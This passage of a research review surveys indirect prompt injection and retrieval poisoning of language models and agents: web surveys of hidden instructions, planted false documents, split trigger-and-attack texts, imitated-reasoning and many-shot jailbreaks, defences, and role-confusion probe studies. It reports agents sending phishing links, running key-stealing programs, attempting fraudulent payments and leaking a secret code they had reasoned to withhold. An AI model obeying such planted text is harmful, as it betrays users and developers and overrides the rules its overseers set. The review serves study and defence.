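The trials also leave out most of what makes agents dangerous, since the models only wrote summaries and had no tools or developer's rules. Khodayari and colleagues warn that real agents could be more or less susceptible. The 13 models included GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, and none from Anthropic or Google. Andrews ran a small test on three Claude models using headers written for the purpose. The models did not act on the headers by default, but they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs when the user's request told them to follow the site's directions. In Anthropic's own 2025 tests of its browser agent, which Andrews cites, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. Those tests used deliberate attacks on an agent that could act, while most people who hid instructions in the surveyed pages had apparently written one line and done nothing more.

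### Why other counts differ

Several companies also looked for hidden instructions on the web in 2026. Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google searched Common Crawl and published *AI threats in the wild* in April. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published the same week, presented cases from the security company Forcepoint. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two fraud campaigns. Andrews's study of headers, done for the security company Signals Corps, appeared in October.

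| Report | Where they looked | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts |
| Google | Common Crawl, November 2025 to February 2026 | A 32% rise in malicious injections |
| Sewani | Live websites | 10 selected cases |
| Zscaler | Malicious websites | 2 campaigns |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses from September 2026 | 30 sites with injection attempts |

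Google's 32% is a relative increase, and Khodayari and colleagues note that Google gave no estimate of how common injections are, so the figure can't be converted into a number of pages. It also covers only the category that Google judged malicious, which excludes the pranks, protests and search-engine tricks that make up much of the larger survey. The increase is measured between two points three months apart, which is weak evidence of a trend. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. According to a passage from the report on Slashdot, most of the people writing the injections seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks, and they had not adopted the more advanced methods in published research.

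Andrews found 30 sites and the larger survey found 7,887 header instances, but the two results are fairly close. Andrews counted sites, and one site can send the same header with thousands of pages. The larger survey also got many of its hosts from Censys and Shodan. At most 179 hosts in its Common Crawl data can have sent such headers, and that sample was about five and a half times the size of Andrews's. The comparison is inexact because Andrews used a Common Crawl edition from almost a year later.

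Andrews also counted text for AI systems that was not an injection. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header of this kind, 7,271 pointed agents to another resource, such as a file describing the site. Of the 30 injection attempts, 22 were pranks. In a separate scan of llms.txt files, which site owners write for AI systems, Signals Corps found injection attempts on two of 113,457 sites.

Forcepoint and Zscaler were looking for threats rather than measuring how common they are, so their small numbers don't contradict the surveys. They chose cases for their seriousness, which makes those cases more serious on average. Forcepoint's ten include attempts at financial fraud, destruction of data and theft of access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Sewani told the magazine that a browser assistant that can only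 summarise is "low-risk", and that the danger grows as an agent is allowed to do more.

Zscaler's cases come closest to showing that someone lost money. In one group of pages, attackers imitated software documentation and instructed AI agents to make a payment. The other group imitated a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results, then used styling to hide the instructions. The requested payment was 0.0012 ether, a few dollars. A Zscaler director suspected that the attackers chose a sum small enough to stay within an agent's spending limit.

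The OECD incident database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The database marks that summary as AI-generated, and the evidence for it is weak. SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. Those payments may have come from elsewhere, so they don't show that any agent paid.

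## Planted documents: being retrieved and being believed

Most of the hidden instructions that surveys have found on the web were aimed at any program that read them. Changing the answer to one particular question is harder, because the planted text must reach the context when a user asks that question, and the model must then use it instead of the other documents or what it learned in training. Researchers usually study this with false statements rather than instructions. They add a few documents to a large corpus, ask the question, and check whether the model gives the answer they chose.

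### Five texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on three standard question sets, two with corpora from Wikipedia and one with a corpus of web pages. They took 100 questions from each set, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question, and planted five short texts supporting each wrong answer. One of their examples is the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" with the answer "Tim Cook".

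| Question set | Texts in the corpus | Planted share of what the retriever returned | Attack success rate, PaLM 2 | Attack success rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% | 92% |

These figures are for an attacker who could not inspect the retriever. Across the eight models in the study, all of them now old, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. A large corpus gave little protection, because a retriever keeps only the best matches however many texts it searches. The setup also favoured the attacker, because the retriever returned five texts and the researchers had planted five, so the model usually saw only planted texts. When the retriever returned more than five, the model also saw genuine texts and the success rate fell.

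To poison an answer, a text must be retrieved and must mislead the model. Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one of these conditions. Texts that closely resembled the question but contained no false answer were always retrieved, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to only 3% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset. False passages with nothing added to help the retriever find them made up about half of what it returned, and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, such passages needed no addition to be retrieved, presumably because a passage that answers a question already resembles it.

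The attacker also needs a way into the corpus. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, which the researchers who made it considered conservative. An employee could do the same to a company's internal pages, and anyone can put up a website.

### Getting past the retriever

An instruction is harder to get retrieved than a false answer. An order to forward someone's mail has nothing to do with travel expenses, so its vector is far from that of a question about them, and the genuine documents on expenses are almost always closer. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, point out that most earlier injection studies had avoided this problem. Some had the user ask about the "latest email" and made the malicious email the latest. Chang and colleagues put a single malicious text into each of 11 corpora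 of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. When they asked ordinary questions, the text never ranked among the top five results.

They then divided the planted text into two parts, a "trigger fragment" that makes it resemble the question and an "attack fragment" that contains the instruction. A single such text reached the top five almost every time on most of the corpora. The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the question, and again the number of documents made no visible difference. In one medical corpus, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of about 0.64 to the question, and the attack never failed. On MS-MARCO, that figure averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and went as high as 0.82 where it failed. A corpus with plenty of good material on a subject therefore has some protection, and the easiest questions to attack are those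 that few documents answer.

Chang and colleagues also tested what happened after retrieval. In simple RAG systems built on 11 open models, a text demanding the answer "Yes" to every question succeeded close to 100% of the time with most models. They then gave agents a real mailbox from the archive of Enron, a defunct energy company, and asked ten ordinary questions about its contents, planting one malicious email for each question. The table shows the results for the version of the attack that was generally most effective.

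| What the email demanded | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run a program that steals login keys (one agent) | 2% | 22% |
| Run the same kind of program (team of agents) | 80% | 36% |

The email reached the context in at least 98% of these runs, so the differences come from what the agents did with it. GPT-4o almost never ran the program when working alone but usually did as part of a team. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code trusts a program from another agent and never sees the email the program came from. Their conclusion that a retrieved text can "consistently hijack system behavior" is too strong, since their table includes rates of 2% and 4%, but 80% is a serious result for one email.

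Both models date from 2024. The attacker must also anticipate the question and have access to the embedding model or a similar one. A trigger made for one small embedding model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. Chang and colleagues tested only retrievers that compare vectors, whereas many real systems also match words or re-rank the results.

Two other studies suggest that these extra steps help. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents among 67,941 posts from a security forum. Vector search returned both documents of a pair in 19 of 50 attempts, and in none when Thornton added BM25, which matches words. Texts adapted to both kinds of search were retrieved in 20 to 44% of attempts, though they competed with only 2,000 posts. But on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, all 25 pairs were retrieved with or without BM25. Thornton counts these as failed attacks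 because the documents were also retrieved for harmless questions, which makes them easier to notice, though an attacker who didn't mind being noticed would count them as successes.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that splitting documents into chunks also weakens planted text. With the smallest chunks they tried, the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question, and it needed about 70% to survive re-ranking. This probably matters most for long documents, since Zou and colleagues kept each false passage to about 30 words, which should normally fit into one chunk.

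### A filter with nothing to prevent

A search service can try to screen out doctored pages instead of relying on genuine documents to compete with them. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter that scores each page for relevance, signs of search-engine tricks, and text that looks like an instruction. It removes pages that score above a threshold and moves the next ones up. The researchers tested it on 300 questions about scientific claims, each with four kinds of doctored page. Depending on the retriever, 85–94% of these pages reached the top ten without the filter and 14–16% with it. The filter wrongly removed about 0.6% of clean results. They had used all four kinds of page to develop the filter, and nobody tried to design a page to get past it.

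In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues chose 104 cases in which the doctored page reached the top five and checked what models did with it. The filter removed the page in 83 of those cases, but even without the filter, they could not confirm that any model carried out the planted instruction.

Exposure to doctored pages is not the same as harm. A filter that keeps out 83% of them does not necessarily prevent 83% of successful attacks, and this study confirmed no successful attacks. But the result is weak evidence that such pages are harmless. The two models were small, and even with clean pages they judged only 38 to 52% of the claims correctly. The researchers cut each source to 450 characters and required short answers in a fixed form. Two planned human reviewers were unavailable, and the researchers settled their rules for counting a hijack after looking at preliminary labels. Four of the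 104 cases remained unresolved in every condition.

The kind of instruction probably mattered too. In Chang and colleagues' test, models from the same Qwen3 family as one of these two almost always obeyed, but they only had to output the word "Yes". Some of the SearchInject instructions required a separate task, such as putting text into a cipher. Five answers looked like successful hijacks at first but did not contain the cipher text. A small model may have attempted the task and failed.

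### Why a document needs no instruction

If the shoe shop's assistant repeats the false returns period from a planted help page, it is following only the developer's rule to answer from the shop's documents. A model could therefore follow the instruction hierarchy perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

The developer also can't just tell the model to prefer what it learned in training, because developers use RAG for subjects that the training data didn't cover or on which it is out of date. When a document contradicts what the model learned, the document may be false, or the world may have changed since training. The shop's returns period is even harder, because the model learned nothing about it in training, so only another document can contradict the false page.

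Experiments mostly use public facts, which a model may have learned in training. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) summarises earlier research, which found that models often follow a document that contradicts what they learned if it is coherent and sounds authoritative, and that hedged or unsupported claims have less influence. Newer and stronger models may check documents against what they learned more often.

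Zhurekbay and colleagues' own tests support this only in part. They planted one document per question, so at most one of the five retrieved texts was false, and used only questions that the system had previously answered correctly. A PoisonedRAG text got its false answer into 46% of GPT-5.5's responses on Natural Questions, 46% on HotpotQA and 30% on MS-MARCO. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 55%, 66% and 40%. The older GPT-4o did better than both, with 33%, 44% and 25%. Chang and colleagues, also using one planted text, report 58% on Natural Questions for Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The studies may have used different questions, but the results don't look like steady progress. The rates are well below those of 2024, apparently mainly because the system now retrieves four genuine documents along with the false one.

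How a text accounts for the conflict also matters. One type of planted text in the study, which presented the correct answer as outdated rather than wrong, succeeded with GPT-5.5 on 76%, 91% and 69% of the questions in the three sets. A text that called the correct answer a misconception did no better than the plain false statement. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use what it learned in training to reject a claim that was never true, but can't rule out that something has changed since then. This seems right, and the problem is difficult to fix because a real update looks the same as a false one.

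Models also differ in how readily they pass on dangerous advice. When Thornton gave five models documents with planted advice, such as a suggestion to switch off a login check, GPT-5.3 passed on usable instructions in 7 of 15 scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. With so few scenarios, differences much smaller than this one could be due to chance.

### Defended systems, and how to count a failure

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tried several published defences. The table gives the percentage of responses on Natural Questions that contained the false answer, again with one PoisonedRAG text per question. InstructRAG tells the model to be sceptical of its documents. TrustRAG filters out passages that seem inconsistent with the others or with the model's knowledge. RobustRAG has the model answer from separate groups of passages, then takes a vote. AstuteRAG has the model reconcile the passages with its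 own knowledge before answering.

| Model | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 61 | 63 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 39 | 47 | 17 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49 | 21 | 43 | 13 | 21 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50 | 17 | 47 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 14 | 50 | 21 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 19 | 44 | 6 | 47 |

Voting works fairly well on every model, as expected when genuine passages outnumber the single false one. AstuteRAG works extremely well on GPT-5.2 but is almost useless on GPT-5 mini. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one model will protect another, even one from the same company.

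TrustRAG appears to do very little, but that may be partly because Zhurekbay and colleagues, like Zou and colleagues, count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response. Even a response that says "one source gives Tim Cook, but this is wrong" would count as a success. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how much difference this makes. They asked Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, and had another model judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim or only mentioned it.

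Without a defence, 60 answers contained the false claim and 35 endorsed it. With the researchers' version of TrustRAG, 60 answers still contained it but only 11 endorsed it, so word matching alone would make the defence look worthless. The researchers read the 20 answers that word matching counted as new failures caused by TrustRAG. In 14 of them, the model mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. The judging model was unsure about nine or ten answers in each condition, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the drop in endorsements is much larger than that.

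In 2024, Zou and colleagues compared word matching with human judgement and found close agreement. For GPT-4, the two methods gave 97% and 92% respectively. Both findings can be correct. When all five retrieved texts support the same false answer, the model repeats it. When four genuine texts disagree with the planted one, the model is more likely to discuss the conflict, and word matching can't capture that discussion.

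Dahal and Xiong also added a line to the prompt asking the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With that line, the share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. In the other study, InstructRAG's sceptical instructions mostly helped, including on a closely related Llama model, so the wording probably matters a good deal. A developer who adds such a line should at least test it.

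Several of these defences depend on false passages being a minority. In Dahal and Xiong's tests on HotpotQA, a voting method adapted from RobustRAG endorsed the false claim on 38% of questions with one planted passage and 71% with five. A detector that looks for odd patterns in the retriever's scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage and none with five. TrustRAG did much better, endorsing the false claim on about 10% of questions in both cases. Zhurekbay and colleagues did not test five planted documents, so their low figures for voting don't show that it would protect a newer model whose sources are mostly false.

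### Persuasion that need not be false

Sellers can influence a model that helps people shop without lying to it. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) rewrote product descriptions using techniques from human psychology and asked models of various sizes for recommendations. Signs of popularity, or "social proof", consistently made the models recommend a product more often and rank it higher. Claims that a product was scarce or exclusive, which sellers use to attract people, had the opposite effect, so a technique that works on customers may not work on their assistants.

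Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had AI agents shop in a simulated store. An agent opened the pages of two similar products and put the one it judged better in the cart. The researchers added a line to some pages, such as "This product is a best seller!" They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and had 30 people make the same kind of choice. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

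| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Extra line | Extra line, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| o4-mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano appeared hard to influence because it nearly always chose the first product it saw. Most of the other models seem to have chosen by ratings first, then by price if the ratings were equal. If both were equal, one line of marketing could decide the choice. The most effective line claimed that Wirecutter, a product review site, had made the item its top pick.

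Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. For ratings this holds for nearly all the models, but for the extra line only 8 of the 17 exceeded the human figure. It is debatable how much of this is a fault. Choosing the better-rated of two similar products is sensible, and a reviewer's recommendation is a good reason to choose between products that are otherwise equal. But the agents accepted the recommendation with only the seller's page as evidence for it. Telling the agent that the user distrusts expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of the line, but agents then followed that preference just as rigidly and neglected everything else.

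An effect is easier to call harmful when the task has a correct answer. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models on picking out good academic papers. Adding a prestigious affiliation, such as a famous laboratory, reduced accuracy by as much as 32.5%, with the largest drop in Gemini 3 Pro. Such an affiliation could lead a model to the wrong paper even if it were true.

### Two public cases

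In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested public chatbots with an invented article on a personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by how good they were at eating hot dogs and put Germain first. Within about a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search features were repeating the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The test shows that someone with no technical skill can get a false claim into a chatbot's answer by publishing an ordinary web page. But hardly anyone else had written about the subject, so the test is much less informative about questions that thousands of reliable pages answer.

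The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some analysts believe they are aimed at search engines and language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Critics objected that NewsGuard had asked only about claims the network was spreading, and that many of its questions assumed the falsehood was true or asked the chatbot to write it up. Later that year, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots with its own set of questions and found disinformation in 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly on narrow topics that reputable outlets had barely covered.

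The two percentages measure different things, so the lower one doesn't refute the higher. NewsGuard's figure shows what happens when someone asks about a planted claim, often in a leading way, while the later study's is closer to what an ordinary user might see. The later researchers blame gaps in coverage ("data voids") rather than successful manipulation by the network. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that the two explanations are compatible, since a planted text is most likely to reach the context when few genuine documents match the question.

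## Why models obey text that sounds like the user

A false help page can mislead a model that follows the instruction hierarchy, but an order in a web page should have no effect on it. Yet such orders sometimes work. Ye and colleagues argue that the model infers who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, which they call role confusion. Another possible explanation is that the model registers the page's "tool" label and disregards it.

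A model that could identify where text came from could reject an order in a web page however it was worded. Without that ability, it has to detect attacks by their resemblance to those in its training, and a new wording may get past it. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly rely on resemblance. This would explain why models score well on fixed collections of attacks but do badly against people who keep adjusting theirs.

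### How a role probe works

Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the model's internal state at that token. These numbers reflect the surrounding text as well as the token itself. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from them, in this case the role.

The obvious way to train one would be on ordinary chats. But in a chat, text with a user label also sounds like a user, so a classifier could get every answer right by detecting questions and requests, and would reveal nothing about the label. Ye and colleagues avoided this by keeping the words the same:

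1. They took 250 passages of ordinary, non-conversational text, mostly from the web.
2. They wrapped each passage in five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning, which many models write before they answer.
3. They ran the model on all 1,250 copies and recorded its internal state at each token of the passage, leaving out the label itself.
4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the label from that state.
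5. They applied the classifier to real conversations, which it had never seen.

For an internal state h, the classifier gives each role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the vector w and the number b for each role. The probability for "user" is the token's user score, which the researchers call "Userness". Since the copies contain the same words, the classifier can only learn from the changes that the labels cause. The researchers also added random filler to some copies so that a passage's position would not give its label away.

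The score measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the state that a given label produces in neutral text. Ye and colleagues describe it more loosely as the role that the model "perceives".

### A conversation about tomatoes

In the first real conversation, a beginner gardener asked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, two questions about growing tomatoes. The transcript included the model's reasoning and answer for each question. The researchers ran the full transcript through the model three times, with different labels each time, and measured how strongly the reasoning passages scored as the model's own reasoning.

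| Labels on the conversation | Reasoning score of the reasoning passages |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| Everything labeled as user text | 85% |

With correct labels, the gardener's questions scored 3% for reasoning and the answers 5%, so the probe could tell the parts apart. When everything had a user label, the reasoning passages scored only 2% for user text.

The probe had learned only how labels change the internal state, but it gave almost the same result after the labels were removed. Ye and colleagues conclude that a reasoning style changes the state in the same way a reasoning label does, and more strongly when the two conflict.

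They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and labeled them as tool output, as if someone had planted them in a web page.

| Model | User score, user label | User score, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

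Style matters far more than the label. If the label alone determined the result, the middle column would be close to zero. The label does have some effect, since the tool score was never above about 5% under a user label.

However, the probe reads only the directions that best separated the labels in neutral text, and a model might also record the label elsewhere in its internal state. The experiments therefore show only that style dominates one role signal, which doesn't establish the paper's claim that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal states).

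### From the score to what the model does

To relate the user score to behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a Wikipedia page containing a planted command to upload a file of simulated passwords. The command was identical in all 1,000 trials, but the text around it came in 212 versions. Some versions attributed the command to the user, some to a tool or the assistant, and some to nobody. The researchers measured the user score of the command alone and grouped the trials by that score. The attack's success rate rose almost steadily from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. The score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the command's claimed source.

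Ye and colleagues got six OpenAI models to answer harmful requests 61% of the time on average by using text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When they removed the style but kept the argument, the rate fell to 10%. They have since written that the leading closed models can mostly resist this imitation.

The evidence from inside models is narrower than the evidence from outside. The researchers probed only the four open models in the table, and ran the 1,000 trials on just one of them. They tested o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5 only from outside, because OpenAI doesn't publish those models' internal states. They also tested GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and MiniMax M2 only from outside. The similar behaviour of these seven models suggests that they also confuse roles, but the researchers didn't look inside them to check. All of the models date from 2025, and none came from Anthropic or Google.

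### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

The argument has four premises:

1. A role label changes a model's internal state in a way that a probe can read.
2. The style of a text changes the state in the same way, and usually more.
3. The more user-like the state is, the more often the model obeys.
4. The user-like state is the reason it obeys.

There is direct evidence for the first two in the models that Ye and colleagues probed, and the trial on gpt-oss-20b provides evidence for the third. The fourth is harder to establish, because the surrounding text might change the internal state and the behaviour separately.

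The usual test of a causal claim is to alter the model's internal state directly while leaving the text unchanged. Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, tried this on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and imitated reasoning, after finding the same pattern as the paper's main results. Pushing the state along the probe's reasoning direction changed the probe's score but not the attacks' success rate. Mogford then tried a direction built to separate successful attempts from refused ones, and it barely changed the success rate either. The method was therefore too weak to support or refute the causal claim.

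Mogford then replaced the model's entire internal state for the imitated passage with its state for a plain rewording. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. Two other findings count somewhat against the causal claim. About 95% of the difference between the imitated and reworded passages lay outside the directions the probe measures, and its score no longer predicted success among passages of the same style. Mogford considers the question open.

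Ye replied in the comments as charlescye, agreeing that the probe's directions measure the role signal rather than control it. Ye said the causal evidence comes from the trials with the fixed command. Any other explanation for the link would need a factor that responds to both real labels and false claims about the source, and also drives obedience. Ye argued that such a factor would be the role signal or part of it.

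This is a good argument, but it assumes that the surrounding text affects obedience only through the perceived role. The text might also make the command look more or less like an attack that the model has learned to refuse. This could explain the result if the command looked less like an attack in the versions that happened to sound most like a user, even if real labels had no effect on how much it looked like one. Controlling for the claimed source makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

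The causal claim still seems plausible for planted user commands. It is weaker for imitated reasoning because, as Ye concedes, rewording a passage changes many things at once. Mogford's attempts all used imitated reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whether a direction derived from user and tool text could control how a model responds to a planted command.

### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

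A model could also identify the source correctly and still follow the instructions in the text. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They trained probes to predict, just before an agent's next step, whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

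They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen case with an injection a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, agent instructions and tasks that were absent from its training. The models' internal states therefore contained good evidence of an injection, whether or not the model obeyed it.

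The probes might have detected only suspicious wording, so Dong and colleagues also had the models choose between pairs of statements about their situation. On Qwen3-8B, the probability the model assigned to "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond" separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.947. When prompted, this model could identify the text as both tool output and a directive.

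This information did not reliably protect Qwen3-8B. Gupta and Tembey (2026) note in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that in 47.0% of 634 cases flagged by the probe, the model recognised the risk in its written reasoning but still took a non-defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. When Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning, attack success on a set of difficult tests fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. At least for this model, many failures seem to come from not using information it already has.

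This doesn't refute Ye and colleagues, because a model may recognise an attack by its wording and still give the text some of a user's authority. Gupta and Tembey looked for this difference by testing several internal signals on 2,000 attacks for each of two models. They compared successful attacks and failed attacks each with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives AUROC for three of the signals.

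| What the signal measures | Qwen3.6, attack succeeded | Qwen3.6, attack failed | Gemma 4, attack succeeded | Gemma 4, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the text resembles a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| How far attention moves away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Whether an injection is present | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The detector that tested whether an injection was present worked best on attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious attack is easy to both recognise and reject. The role signal, adapted from Ye and colleagues, was stronger for attacks that succeeded, as role confusion predicts, though the difference was small on Gemma. Attention predicted success best, so even if role confusion contributes, measuring it isn't necessarily the best way to tell when an attack is working. The successful and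 failed attacks also differed in wording and length, which could account for part of these results.

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) studied the same problem by reading models' written reasoning. They gave three models a system instruction and a later user message that conflicted with it, separated by zero, four or eight harmless exchanges. When a model broke the hierarchy, they checked whether its reasoning had missed an instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or reached the right decision but been contradicted by the final answer.

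Models failed in all three ways. On rule-following tasks, Qwen3.6 mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when no exchanges separated them, but as more exchanges came between them, it increasingly missed the system instruction. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly after reasoning correctly. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that its answer must not contain a secret access code, then included the code in the answer. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, but such cases are hard to explain as confusion about who was speaking.

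### Separating instructions from data

Researchers studied whether models separate instructions from data well before anyone built a role probe. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a model design for keeping the two apart, describes a standard test by Zverev and colleagues. The test has 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and the data it applies to. The researchers add an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores high if it follows the extra instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data.

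According to Ye and colleagues, some earlier studies found poor separation, and others found that moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. But these tests measure only the output, so they can't distinguish a model that misidentifies an instruction's source from one that identifies it correctly but ignores the ranking.

Role labels still matter. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds models, argues that training makes models trust system and user text more than tool output. Companies train for this deliberately, and ordinary chat data reinforces it, because most of the instructions that models follow in that data come from the system or user. The paper also notes that faking role markers inside tool output helps attackers, which it wouldn't if models ignored roles. This is compatible with role confusion, since a model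 can give weight to roles and still be easy to deceive about which role a piece of text has.

Even a model that always identified the source of a text correctly would have to work out what the text means for its task. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, an email from outside a company asks when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the assistant only has to report the question. If the user wants the emails answered, the assistant should consider the question as a request, but it conflicts with a system instruction against sharing project details. The email has the same source label in both cases, so the model can't use the label alone to decide whether to act.

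### When the user imitates another role

Role confusion can also explain some attacks by users. A user can try to get past the rules by imitating a system message or something the model has already said or decided.

System messages have a further weakness: gpt-oss-20b seems to identify them largely by position. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a real, correctly labeled system message at the 100th token. That message got a system score of only about 5%, while unlabeled text at the very start scored close to 100%. On 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, the balance between the system and user scores predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for text length.

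Position might therefore contribute to the failures that Kariyappa and Suh found in long conversations. But they also showed that a model can stop following an instruction it can still find. They told Gemma 4 to answer only in English, and a later user message asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. When they asked it directly whether the request broke the rule, it almost always answered correctly.

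Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, imitates the conversation itself. The user's message contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by a real question of the same kind. With enough examples, the models of the time continued the pattern. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the effect on Llama 3.1 8B and confirmed that it follows a power law. If p is the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer and n is the number of examples, then roughly

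−log p ≈ C · n^(−α)

where C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. Each doubling of n multiplies the left side by the same factor, 2^(−α), so the harmful answer becomes steadily more likely. The attack became practical when context windows grew long enough to hold many examples.

The usual explanation for why many-shot attacks work is in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its context. A developer can't simply train this ability away, because it is also useful. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites research in which performance on ordinary tasks kept improving as examples filled contexts of up to a million tokens. Ye and colleagues suggest that role confusion may also contribute, because in their tests the reasoning score of imitated reasoning started low and rose as the model read more of it. They did not test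 this on many-shot attacks, and both explanations could be true.

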